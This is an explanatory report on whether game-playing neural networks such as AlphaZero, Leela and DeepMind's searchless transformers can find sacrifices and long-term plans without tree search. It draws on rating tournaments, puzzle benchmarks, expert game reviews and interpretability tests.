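# Sacrifice and delayed payoff in game-playing networks without tree search

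## How game programs choose moves, and what removing search leaves

Chess programs such as AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Leela) choose moves using a neural network and a tree search. The network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are learned from examples. The tree search is a separate procedure that plays out possible future moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017 for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Leela is an open-source program based on the same design.

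A game program can use search to check whether giving up a knight now is likely to help it win later. Researchers can also switch the search off and let the network choose moves on its own. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues asked strong human players to review the games of one such network, and the players found that it often gave up material for a long-term gain. Either such a network does some planning internally, or much of what looks like planning can happen without any.

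### A sacrifice, ply by ply

In chess, a "move" can mean a turn by one side or a turn by each side. A ply is always a single turn by one side, so the third ply of a line is the first player's second turn, after the opponent's reply.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give an example that this report uses throughout. White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. These three moves, or plies, are the position's principal variation, the best line of play for both sides.

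The knight move is a sacrifice. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, count a line as a sacrifice if the player's material balance drops below its starting value at any point in the principal variation. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so White is three points down after the second ply and wins on the third. A computer can apply this definition easily, but it covers very different cases. A knight given up one ply before mate qualifies, and so does a pawn given up for pressure that brings an advantage thirty moves later, even though nobody could write down the full line that justifies the pawn sacrifice.

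The example is a puzzle from Lichess, a free chess site. Its puzzles are positions from real games with one clearly winning move and a stored solution. Ruoss and colleagues tested their networks on 10,000 of them and counted a puzzle as solved only if the network found all of the player's moves in the solution. Each puzzle has a difficulty rating that reflects how often people solve it.

Those ratings, like the ratings of players, are on the Elo scale. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

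E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) puts human ratings at roughly 500 for weak players and 3000 for the strongest, though the figures vary between rating systems. Rating differences are meaningful only within one pool of players. For example, the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues had a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs.

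### The network and the search around it

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write AlphaZero's network as (p, v) = f(s), where s is a position. The policy network is the part that outputs p, a probability for each legal move. The value network is the part that outputs v, a single number that predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The two parts share most of their layers. Current Leela networks, as Monroe and colleagues describe them, keep this arrangement but replace v with separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

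Both programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a path of moves down a growing tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree, which the network evaluates once. The search then updates the running average of every move along the path with this value, flipping its sign at each ply because what is good for one side is bad for the other.

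A formula decides which path a simulation takes. In Leela's version, which Sandmann and colleagues set out, the simulation follows at each position the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N).

Q is the average value found so far below the move, P is the probability the policy network gives the move, and N is the number of earlier simulations that took it. "Total visits" is the sum of N over all moves in the position. The factor c sets the balance between the two terms and grows slowly with the number of visits. Early on, the second term dominates, so the search favors moves with high P. As N grows, that term shrinks and Q dominates. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

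This makes the search very selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program of the time, examined 70 million. AlphaZero still won their match without losing a game.

### How the result of a search passes into the weights

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, with 800 simulations for every move. For each position in these games the program stores two things: the share of visits that each move received, written π, and the final result of the game, z. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

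(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty that keeps the weights from growing large. The sum runs over the legal moves a. The first part pulls the value prediction towards the actual result. The second part is the cross-entropy between the search's visit shares and the network's own probabilities, and it is smallest when the two are equal.

In an invented position with two sensible moves, a knight sacrifice and a quiet retreat, the policy network gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.10 and the retreat 0.90. The first simulations therefore mostly follow the retreat, but a few enter the sacrifice and continue past the loss of the knight to positions that the value network scores highly. If the average value settles at 0.6 for the sacrifice and 0.1 for the retreat, and c is held at 2 for simplicity, the selection formula balances the two moves at a score of about 0.6 when the sacrifice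 has about 700 visits and the retreat about 100.

The training target for the sacrifice is therefore 700/800 = 0.875. With the network's current probabilities, the cross-entropy loss is −0.875 ln 0.10 − 0.125 ln 0.90, or about 2.03. The loss would fall to 0.69 if the network assigned the sacrifice a probability of 0.50, and to its minimum of 0.38 at 0.875. Training adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, which here raises the probability of the sacrifice. After enough of these updates, one pass through the network returns much of what the search found with 800 simulations.

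The gain also compounds, because the next search starts from a higher P for the sacrifice and so spends more simulations on the lines that follow it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the search as a "policy improvement operator" because its visit shares usually select much stronger moves than the raw probabilities, and training moves the raw probabilities towards those shares. However, a good sacrifice with a tiny P may get too few visits for the search to establish its value. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the probabilities at the root of the tree, partly to give such moves a chance of being searched.

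The visit shares can still reflect a gain that none of the 800 simulations played out, because the search uses the value network's estimate wherever a simulation stops. In training, every position in a game gets the final result as its label. If White is a knight down at move 20 and wins at move 60, the position at move 20 gets the same label as the one just before mate. A single result is noisy evidence about any one position, but over millions of games the value network can learn that certain positions are worth giving up a knight to reach.

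Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed a similar method called expert iteration and measured how well a network learns from a search in one imitation step. They used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. They trained one network to predict only the move that a search of 10,000 simulations had chosen, and another to match the search's visit shares. Both networks picked the search's move a little over half the time, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit shares show which choices are close, so training can focus on accuracy where the choice matters more. With more data, the visit-share network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. A single pass through the network thus matched 10,000 simulations, though the search was weak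 by AlphaZero's standards because it judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game.

The broader term for this is amortised planning, which means training a network to give immediately the answer that a search would reach, so that the searching happens during training instead of play. The training doesn't have to use self-play. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish 16 score about 15 billion position-move pairs, which took roughly 8,864 days of computing, and trained networks to predict the scores. They measured 4.5 milliseconds per position for AlphaZero's policy network, compared with 293 milliseconds for a search of 400 simulations. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same approach to language models.

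Almost every chess game soon reaches a position that no one has recorded, so a lookup table could not choose moves for a whole game. In the puzzle test of Ruoss and colleagues, only 1.33 percent of the starting positions also occurred in the training data. What the network learns in training therefore has to apply to positions it has never received.

### Two kinds of player without a search

"Without search" can describe two kinds of player. The first, the raw policy, runs the network once on the current position and plays the move with the highest probability. It uses the rules of chess only to exclude illegal moves.

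The value-maximising player uses the value network instead. For each legal move, the program works out the resulting position and evaluates it with the network. It then plays the move whose resulting position has the lowest value for the opponent. This amounts to a search one ply deep, because the program constructs each next board from the rules and compares the alternatives outside the network, although Ruoss and colleagues list it as a player without search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) makes a corresponding distinction in its account of training, between a greedy improvement of one step and the improvement over several steps that a tree search gives. AlphaZero's value-maximising player took 127 milliseconds per position, about 28 times as long as its raw policy, because it evaluated the legal moves one by one.

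If a value-maximising player beats the raw policy of the same program, part of its lead may come from the free ply and the thirty or so extra passes, so the result would not by itself show that the value network has better judgement. The free ply does little to explain a sacrifice, however. In the example above, the value network receives a board with the knight on g6 and material still level. The pawn has yet to capture and the rook has yet to give mate, so any allowance for those moves has to come from the network.

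The main networks of Ruoss and colleagues fall between one-ply search and a raw policy. They take a position and one proposed move as input and predict how good that move is. This is not quite a one-ply search, because no outside procedure updates the board. But each legal move still needs its own pass through the network, and the moves are compared outside it. Only the raw policy chooses a move in a single pass, which makes it the cleaner test of what the weights contain.

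### Four explanations of a good sacrifice

The loss depends only on the network's output probabilities, not on how the network computes them. If a raw policy plays the knight to g6, at least four kinds of computation could have produced the move.

The simplest way a network could find such a sacrifice without search is by recalling a pattern. Many training games contain a knight landing next to a cornered king with a rook ready to swing across, and the weights may link that arrangement directly to the move. Jenner and colleagues mention the knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, as something a network could play from the current position alone. Recall should fail when the arrangement is intact but a distant detail makes the sacrifice unsound. For example, if a black bishop on the far side of the board guards h4, the rook's check no longer mates, but a network that relied on the pattern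 alone would still give up the knight.

A learned estimate of the position's value is less tied to any one move. A player with active pieces against an exposed king tends to win, even a knight down, so the network may give more probability to moves that lead to such positions without representing any particular continuation. This is the natural explanation for slow sacrifices, which have no short line to represent. If it is right, the probability of the sacrifice should vary gradually with general features such as the king's shelter, including for unfamiliar moves that reach the same kind of position, which a stored pattern would miss. A change that refutes one exact line but leaves those features alone, like the bishop guarding h4, should have only a small effect.

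Look-ahead is computation about particular future moves that affects the choice of the present one. Here, the network would have to represent the rook's arrival on h4 before the knight has moved. A network with working look-ahead should stop choosing the sacrifice once the bishop guards h4, but a network without it could do the same if it had learned a pattern for guarding bishops. Evidence from inside the network is therefore better. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's internal values, should be able to recover the rook move, and disturbing the values that carry it should lower the probability of the knight move. Researchers need both results, because a probe might recover h4 merely because a rook attacks it, and a careless disturbance can damage any choice. Jenner and colleagues report both kinds of evidence for Leela's policy network.

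Learned search is look-ahead that compares several lines of play. A network could instead look ahead along only one line, suggested by a pattern. To establish learned search, an experimenter would have to find traces of a line that the network ends up rejecting, then show that making this line look better or worse changes which first move the network ranks highest. Jenner and colleagues reserve the word "search" for this kind of comparison, and they did not test for it.

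Evidence for one of these explanations is not necessarily evidence against the others. AlphaZero's tree search combines several methods. The policy network proposes moves, the search follows them to some depth, and the value network evaluates the position where the search stops. A single pass through a network could combine similar steps, using a pattern to select the knight move, looking a few plies ahead, and estimating the value of the final position.

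## Playing strength with the search switched off

Before looking inside a network, researchers can measure how well it plays alone and how much stronger it gets with tree search. Ruoss and colleagues made a broad comparison of this kind in a tournament where AlphaZero and Leela both played with and without search.

### The same networks with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues entered three networks of their own, with 9, 136 and 270 million weights, trained on positions from 10 million Lichess games. For AlphaZero they used a network from 2020, and for Leela a network named T82. They entered each of these two programs three times: as a raw policy, as a value-maximising player and with a tree search of 400 simulations per move. Every pair of players met in 400 games, starting from a range of standard openings so that the games would differ. The ratings have margins of error between 15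 and 25 points.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, raw policy | 1777 | 56.1 |
| AlphaZero, value-maximising | 1992 | 82.0 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6 |
| Leela T82, raw policy | 2292 | 88.6 |
| Leela T82, value-maximising | 2418 | 95.9 |
| Leela T82, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6 |
| DeepMind network, 9 million weights | 2025 | 88.9 |
| DeepMind network, 136 million weights | 2259 | 94.5 |
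| DeepMind network, 270 million weights | 2299 | 95.4 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8 |

Search adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's raw policy and 566 to Leela's. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero's raw policy has an expected score of about two points in a 100-game match against AlphaZero with search, and Leela's has one of about four against Leela with search. Leela's raw policy is only 178 Elo points below AlphaZero with search, so a newer network without search comes fairly close to an older one that runs 400 simulations.

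Most of the benefit of search comes from going deeper than one ply. A value-maximising player looks one ply ahead by evaluating the position after each legal move. This adds 126 points for Leela, and tree search adds another 440. For AlphaZero, the two steps add 215 and 478 points. The deeper search doesn't have to take longer, since Leela took about 117 milliseconds per move as a value-maximising player and about 116 with 400 simulations.

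The playing strength of a raw policy also depends on what it learned to predict. Ruoss and colleagues trained three small networks on the same number of examples. One predicted the value of a position, one predicted the value of a proposed move, and the third predicted only Stockfish's favorite move. The third was rated about 250 points lower than the other two. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that most of this gap would close if the network learned from Stockfish's scores for all the moves. Leela's policy network trains on the share of search visits each move received, so it is a better guide to how well a network can play with a single forward pass.

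Search can also keep adding strength well beyond 400 simulations. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program whose raw policy was rated 1,658 on the project's own scale. With 100,000 searches per move, its rating rose by 1,593 points to 3,251. Returns diminished, and the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 of those points.

In Go, the original AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rates the full program at 5,185 and its raw network at 3,055. With a gap of 2,130 points, the raw network would be expected to win about five games in a million, so the gap must have been measured through opponents of intermediate strength. The raw network was still a strong player. A commenter in the online discussion *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search* points out that it was only about 100 points below AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program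 that used search and had beaten a professional. The Go gap is not directly comparable with the chess gaps because the rating scales and the amounts of search differ. Draws are also common in strong chess and very rare in Go, which tends to keep chess ratings closer together.

### Newer networks

Most of the recent progress in searchless chess has come from transformers, the type of network behind language models. AlphaZero's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighboring squares. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress*, such a network needs at least seven steps to carry information from one corner of the board to the opposite one. In a transformer, every square can draw on every other in a single layer. The Leela team found that the raw policy of BT4, a transformer from February 2024, was 270 points stronger than that of T78, the team's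 best convolutional network, although BT4 was slightly smaller and needed less computation.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reported ratings of 2347 for the raw policy of a similar transformer and 2385 for its value-maximising player. Monroe and colleagues then tested Leela-CF, a transformer with 191 million weights, against the DeepMind networks and a convolutional Leela network of about the same size. Each pair played 200 games, and the margins of error are about 36 to 40 points.

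| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, raw policy | 2374 | 93.5 |
| Leela-CF, value-maximising | 2466 | 97.2 |
| Convolutional Leela, raw policy | 2096 | 82.1 |
| Convolutional Leela, value-maximising | 2168 | 92.5 |
| DeepMind network, 270 million weights | 2299 | 94.2 |

Leela-CF's raw policy is 75 points stronger than the DeepMind network, though it makes only one pass per move. The DeepMind network makes one pass for every legal move and needs about 56 times as much computation. Play at this level therefore does not require comparing the legal moves one by one outside the network.

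Monroe and colleagues also put Leela-CF and the convolutional network into the full Leela program and played matches of 2,000 games. With search, Leela-CF's lead fell from 278 points to between 105 and 112. The convolutional network may have been able to find by searching some of what Leela-CF produces in a single pass, as amortised planning would predict. However, about half of these games were draws, and that alone would shrink a rating gap.

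A policy network trained on visit shares learns where a search spent its time, which may not best prepare it to play without search. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tried to correct this in BT4, whose design and puzzle score match Leela-CF's. They had the network play against itself with one pass per move and trained it towards moves that improved its predicted result, with a penalty for dropping moves that the original network had rated highly. After 2,000 training steps, the highest-rated version was 17 points stronger than the original, with a margin of 8, and scored 52 percent in 1,000 games against it. Part of this small gain may be luck, because they picked the best of many versions. The training was very short, though, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains from a longer run.

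Sources disagree about what kind of network T82 is. Ruoss and colleagues call it convolutional, with 768 filters and 15 blocks, but add that they had no published description of its design. Sandmann and colleagues studied a T82 network that is a transformer. Miłosz and colleagues give that network's full name as T82-768x15x24h, where "24h" means 24 attention heads, the components that move information between squares in a transformer. Because 768 and 15 match the figures Ruoss and colleagues give, they very probably tested a transformer and misread its type. T82's strength also fits this explanation, since its raw policy is rated almost 200 points above the convolutional Leela network on a scale with the same anchor. The error would not affect the comparison with and without search, but it means T82's rating is not good evidence of what a convolutional network can do.

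### One anchor behind many ratings

A tournament only determines the differences between players' ratings, so someone has to fix one player's rating to set the rest. Ruoss and colleagues fixed their largest network at 2299, its rating after 228 games on Lichess, mostly against other programs. Monroe and colleagues gave the same network the same rating in their own tournament, and Miłosz and colleagues then took BT4's rating from that tournament. Nearly all the chess ratings above therefore depend on those 228 games. If 2299 is too high or too low, these ratings are all off by the same amount, but the differences between them don't change.

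Ratings depend heavily on which opponents are used to set the scale. *CHSM8* (2026), which presents a chess network that follows written instructions about playing style, rates networks by their games against Stockfish. It gives the DeepMind networks with 9, 136 and 270 million weights ratings of 2403, 2584 and 2505. The smallest is rated 378 points higher than in the DeepMind tournament, and the middle one now ranks above the largest instead of below it.

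Results against one opponent can also be a poor guide to results against another. In the same comparison, ChessLFM's rating rose from 1687 to 2001 when it used its own search, which took about 30 times as long per move. Even with search, it lost its match against a searchless network rated only 1890. The measured benefit of search also varies with the opponents. Search added 566 points to Leela's rating in the DeepMind tournament but 396 on Lichess, although the Lichess figures come from only 37 games without search and 44 with it.

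Monroe and Chalmers list AlphaZero's raw policy at 1620 and its value-maximising player at 1853, which they took from the DeepMind paper. The current version lists 1777 and 1992, so they probably used an earlier one.

Full chess programs are usually rated on yet another scale. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela from the Computer Chess Rating Lists in April 2026. Leela-CF's 2374 comes from a separate rating pool, so the gap of more than 1,000 points between it and Leela's 3444 does not measure how much search adds.

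### The "grandmaster level" dispute

Ruoss and colleagues described their largest network as playing at grandmaster level, based on its blitz rating of 2895 from 174 games against people on Lichess. In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Against other programs on the same site, the network's rating was almost 600 points lower.

They offer three explanations for the difference. People often resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes escape defeat because the network can fail to finish a won game. People and programs also rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may have drifted apart. Finally, the network occasionally makes tactical mistakes, which programs exploit more reliably than people do. The chess masters who reviewed its games traced most of its losses against programs to a single blunder in each game. If the third explanation accounts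 for much of the gap, the rating against programs is the better measure of foresight, because programs check the short lines that the network gets wrong.

The forum post *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* challenged the claim soon after the paper appeared. A grandmaster needs a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and the post's author estimated that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings. Lichess also doesn't match people with programs automatically, so the people who played the network had to seek it out and were probably not typical players.

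One of the paper's authors replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against people. The skeptic accepted this and updated the post. The 6–0 result is more informative, because a player has only a 1 in 64 chance of winning six straight games against an equal opponent, ignoring draws. The 365-game record is harder to interpret because the opponents ranged from beginners to grandmasters.

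A commenter on the post raised what seems to me the more serious objection, that the claim should be limited to blitz. 

A person with two hours can check lines that they would have to guess at in blitz, whereas the network does the same computation for each move however much time is on the clock. The network should therefore do worse against people in longer games, but no one has measured how much worse. Miłosz and colleagues note that none of these networks has played at classical time controls, where each player has hours, and they avoid the word "grandmaster" for that reason.

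*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also applies the label "grandmaster-level" to the raw policy of BT4, one of Leela's networks, and reports a 5–0 record against a player rated above 2100. This is weak support for the label, because a player rated 2300 has an expected score of 0.76 against someone rated 2100 and, if there were no draws, would win five games in a row about a quarter of the time.

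The Leela team complained instead that its networks were already at least as strong. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports tests on 1,000 Lichess puzzles, concentrating on those rated between 2200 and 2800. BT4's raw policy solved a larger share than the DeepMind network, even though DeepMind's network evaluated every legal move. The team took DeepMind's scores from DeepMind's paper, so the networks were not tested on exactly the same puzzles. In the later tournament by Monroe and colleagues, Leela-CF's raw policy led by 75 points, which supports the team's claim about playing strength. On the full set of 10,000 puzzles, however, the two players were nearly level, at 93.5 and 94.2 percent.

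The evidence makes it plausible that the best of these networks play online blitz at grandmaster strength. It does not extend to slow games, where a grandmaster's ability to calculate matters most.

### Fischer random chess

Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network on Lichess in Fischer random chess (Chess960), which uses the normal rules but shuffles the pieces on each side's back row at the start. Memorized openings are useless in this variant, and the early positions look unlike those of ordinary games. The network's rating was 1539 against programs, compared with 2054 in standard chess. They concluded that the positions were too far from the training data for the network to handle.

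The 515-point drop is only a rough measure, since the two ratings come from different games and opponents. It also applies to the network with 9 million weights, and the paper reports no such test for the larger networks.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran a related test on a network with about 270 million weights. They trained it to predict only Stockfish's best move, and it played much worse than DeepMind's network of the same size. In a tournament against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in standard chess, with a rating 88 points above the field's average, and fifth in Fischer random, with a rating 110 points below the average.

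Missing opening knowledge cannot fully explain that result. In the Fischer random games, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves before the contestants took over, so the network started from reasonable positions and still did worse. Unfamiliar arrangements of pieces seem to have weakened its play well after the opening.

The same network's rating hardly changed against the mixture of people and programs on Lichess, at 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Fischer random. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so they too play worse in Fischer random, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

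Performance fell less on short tactics than in whole games. Mészáros and colleagues removed all positions with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens, from the training data, then tested the network on 1,000 puzzles with such sets. It solved 54.7 percent of them, compared with 58.8 percent of ordinary puzzles. The network must have learned something about how pieces work that carries over to new combinations, even if its evaluation of positions carries over less well.

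### Strength and foresight

The gap in playing strength between a network with search and the same network without it is fairly strong evidence that a single pass is not equivalent to a 400-simulation search. If it were, adding the search would improve play very little. But a network could look several plies ahead internally and still gain hundreds of rating points from a search that goes further, so the gap does not rule out internal look-ahead.

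A high rating does not show that a network looks ahead. A rating averages over every decision in a game, and most decisions involve no sacrifice or long forced line. A network with only a good estimate of each position's value could therefore score well by picking sensible moves and rarely blundering.

Puzzle scores measure foresight more directly than ratings do, and the two can differ sharply. In the DeepMind tournament, the largest network and Leela's raw policy were only 7 rating points apart, but the network solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles and Leela's policy solved 88.6 percent. The raw policy of Monroe and Chalmers's 6-million-weight transformer was rated about 100 points higher than DeepMind's smallest network, but it solved 65.3 percent of the puzzles, compared with 85.5 percent for DeepMind's network.

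Miłosz and colleagues produced the clearest case of a network getting better at puzzles but worse at playing games. They trained a copy of BT4 directly on puzzle solutions, and its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles excluded from training rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent. However, its rating fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original network. They attribute the fall to a mismatch between the puzzles and the positions that the network reaches in its own games. Puzzles also always contain a winning move, so this training may have encouraged the network to play for a win that wasn't there.

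Solving a puzzle is limited evidence of looking ahead. In the puzzle with the knight move to g6, the network first has to choose the sacrifice. It is then shown the board after the pawn has captured, and only has to find a mate in one. It never has to commit to the whole line in advance, so it could choose the first move by recalling a pattern. A stricter test would pair each puzzle with a near-copy in which the combination fails, like the version with the bishop guarding h4.

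## Sacrifices and slow plans in searchless games

A player solving a puzzle has good reason to consider a sacrifice, but in an ordinary game, giving up material usually brings nothing in return. Ruoss and colleagues recruited players of National Master level, a title below grandmaster, or stronger to review their largest network's online games.

The masters described the network's style as aggressive. It tended not to expose its own king but often gave up material and time to expose the opponent's. It also made slow moves that looked like parts of a plan. In one game it pushed a pawn on the edge of the board three turns in a row until it stood beside the opponent's castled king, and the opponent resigned seven moves later. In another, it moved a bishop to g5, Black drove it away by pushing a pawn from f7 to f6, and the bishop returned to the square it had come from. Nine moves after the bishop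 went to g5, a white rook checked the black king through f7, the square the pawn had left.

### A sound sacrifice, move by move

The simplest example comes from a blitz game against a person rated 2145. The network gave up two pawns so that White's bishop could not stop it from promoting another, which means moving the pawn to the far end of the board and exchanging it for a stronger piece. Stockfish's analysis supported the network's moves.

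A more complicated example is an exchange sacrifice, in which a player gives up a rook for a knight or bishop. The network played Black and was one pawn ahead. A white knight on f3 was the only piece guarding White's pawn on d4, and a black knight on e6 was attacking that pawn.

| Ply | Move | Black's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| – | Position before the sacrifice | +1 |
| 1 | Black's rook takes the knight on f3 | +4 |
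| 2 | White's pawn takes the rook | −1 |
| 3 | Black's knight takes the pawn on d4, attacking White's queen and bishop | 0 |
| 4 | White's queen moves to d3 | 0 |
| 5 | Black's knight takes the bishop on f5 | +3 |
| 6 | White's pawn takes the knight | 0 |
| 7 | Black's queen moves to e5, adding a second attacker against that pawn | 0 |
| 8 | White's king steps aside to a1 | 0 |
| 9 | Black's bishop takes the pawn on f5 | +1 |

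Black's lead dropped below its starting level on the second ply and returned to it on the ninth. Black later won two more pawns, and White resigned with two rooks and two pawns against a rook, a bishop and seven pawns.

The masters judged this sacrifice correct and called it long-term. But much of the idea takes only three plies, in which Black removes the piece guarding d4 and then uses that square. Chess books teach this as a standard pattern, so the network could have recalled it. It could also have learned that White's position tends to go badly without the knight, or represented the knight's jump to d4 before giving up the rook. The moves are consistent with all three explanations.

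As in the puzzles, the later moves add little evidence of a plan, because the network chooses each move with no record of its earlier ones. By the time it took the pawn on d4, the double attack was one move away. Only the first capture had to reflect, in some form, a gain that was not yet on the board.

In a drawn game, the network, again playing Black, made a sacrifice that took longer to pay off. It let White take a pawn in order to create a pin, which is an attack on a piece that cannot move without exposing its king. On the seventh ply of this line, Black's rook gave check along White's back row, and the bishop that blocked the check was pinned. Black won a pawn back only on move 40, 38 plies after offering its own. Looking ahead might explain the pin, but it is very unlikely to explain the recovery of the pawn, since both players had many reasonable alternatives along the way. A learned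 estimate that this kind of pressure is worth a pawn would be enough to explain the sacrifice.

### Sacrifices that should have failed

Some of the network's sacrifices were mistakes. In one game, it gave up a knight for a pawn to draw the black king into the middle of the board. According to Stockfish, the sacrifice was unsound, but Black had to defend precisely and did not. Six moves later, Black moved a bishop and left the back row open. White's rook soon gave check there, and Black resigned on move 24.

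In another game, the network gave up a rook for a knight and rated the position as better for Black, its own side. Stockfish recommended a different move and rated White as better, and the masters concluded that Stockfish was right. On its next move, the network also rated White as better.

This reversal suggests that the network's first evaluation did not come from looking ahead along this line, and it is stronger evidence about look-ahead than the mistake itself. Only two plies, the network's capture and White's recapture, separated the two evaluations. If the network had followed the line that far and used its evaluation of the resulting position, it would have rated White as better from the start. The network still won the game, so a win against a human opponent is not good evidence that a sacrifice was sound.

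The masters also picked out a blunder that took only one move to refute. The network, as Black, took a pawn on h3 with its bishop. White then pushed a pawn from g3 to g4, which blocked the bishop's retreat and opened a line for White's queen to attack it, and the queen took the bishop on the next turn. The same network had made a sacrifice that paid off on the ninth ply, but here it missed a reply on the second ply. If it looks ahead at all, it does not do so reliably for every capture.

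The masters described the network as optimistic because it preferred moves that set the opponent difficult problems, even when they were not the best moves. But it was trained to predict the win percentages that Stockfish gave to moves, not to make the game difficult for opponents, so when it chooses an unsound sacrifice, it has probably overestimated that move's value.

Such errors can make the network appear to prefer attacking play even if it does not overrate sacrifices on average. Because the network plays the move with the highest predicted value, it tends to choose moves it has overestimated. Suppose a quiet move has a true win percentage of 55 and a sacrifice has 50. If the errors in the two predictions are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, the network will wrongly choose the sacrifice about 4 percent of the time. If the standard deviation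 for the sacrifice is 10 points, that rises to about 31 percent. These numbers are invented, but larger errors for sacrifices are plausible because sacrifices often lead to positions that are hard to evaluate. Ruoss and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Leela's raw policy can also err by avoiding sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues describe a case in which it chose safer moves over a sound rook sacrifice. Networks that play without search therefore do not always favor sacrifices.

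### Short's king walk

Monroe and Chalmers tested their largest transformer, with 243 million weights, on a famous attack from 1991. Nigel Short, playing White against Jan Timman in Tilburg, walked his king up the board in the middle of the game to help give checkmate. A king is normally in danger when it leaves its shelter with many pieces still on the board. The network chose Short's move at each of the four turns of the king's walk.

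White's queen stood on f6, next to the black king's shelter, and could give mate on g7 if another piece protected it there. Keene (1991) explains in *Anabasis* that White's knight could not join the attack because of Black's threats along the long diagonal, so Short used his king instead. Black could do little to stop this. According to the Free Press Journal's *Chess*, one black rook had to stay where it was to guard a pawn on f7, which left Black making waiting moves with the other.

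The king went from g1 to h2, g3, f4 and g5, and Timman resigned. If Black had captured the rook on d7, the king would have moved to h6 to protect g7, and Black could not have stopped the queen from giving mate. According to The Independent, White's other pieces kept the king completely safe on its way.

The mate would have come on the eleventh ply, counting from the first king move. If the network chose that move because it led to mate, it looked much further ahead than in the knight sacrifice on g6, where the mate comes on the third ply. But each of the four king moves was a separate test, and the tests became easier as the distance to mate fell to nine plies at the second move, seven at the third and five at the fourth.

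The first step is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a king move to h2 can look like an ordinary waiting move. Keene thought that Timman, himself a grandmaster, had completely missed its purpose. White was winning in any case, and a simple rook move would have been enough even after what Keene considered Black's best reply. The network may have chosen the first king move for some general reason and found the attack later. Its input also includes the seven previous positions. If Monroe and Chalmers supplied that history, the input for the last move could have included the whole walk so far, which might have made the network more likely to choose another step forward.

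The network probably did not copy Short's game, because it trained only on games that Leela had played against itself. It may still have learned from these games that a king can safely advance when the opponent's pieces are tied down. To find out whether it recognized this particular attack, Monroe and Chalmers could have added a black piece guarding a square on the king's route, then checked whether the network still made the first move. They reported a test like this for another position, but not for the king walk.

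### A trapped rook and a fortress

That position came from a game between Leela and Stockfish in which Leela, playing Black, pushed a pawn to b4 and trapped White's rook on b3. The benefit came later, because Black still had to win the rook or keep it out of play. Stockfish didn't evaluate White as worse until several moves later, despite searching hundreds of millions of positions, and Leela went on to win.

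Monroe and Chalmers gave the position to their transformer without search. It assigned the pawn move a probability of 37 percent, the highest of any move. They then removed White's pawn on b2, which had helped trap the rook, and ran the network again.

| | With the b2 pawn | Without the b2 pawn |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the pawn move to b4 | 37% | 4.76% |
| Predicted win for Black | 40.3% | 17.1% |
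| Predicted draw | 54.1% | 77.7% |
| Predicted loss for Black | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Without the pawn on b2, the network preferred a rook move. Black's expected score fell from 0.67 to 0.56 even though White had one pawn fewer. A network that mainly counted material would have raised Black's expected score. The result also makes it unlikely that the network favors any pawn move that attacks or restricts a rook.

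This test is more informative than the king walk because it changes a fact the idea depends on and measures the effect on the move. But it does not establish that the network looks ahead. The rook, the two pawns and the squares around them are close together, so the network could have learned to recognize a trapped rook from the current board. The bishop guarding h4 in the earlier example would be a harder test because it stands far from the knight and king.

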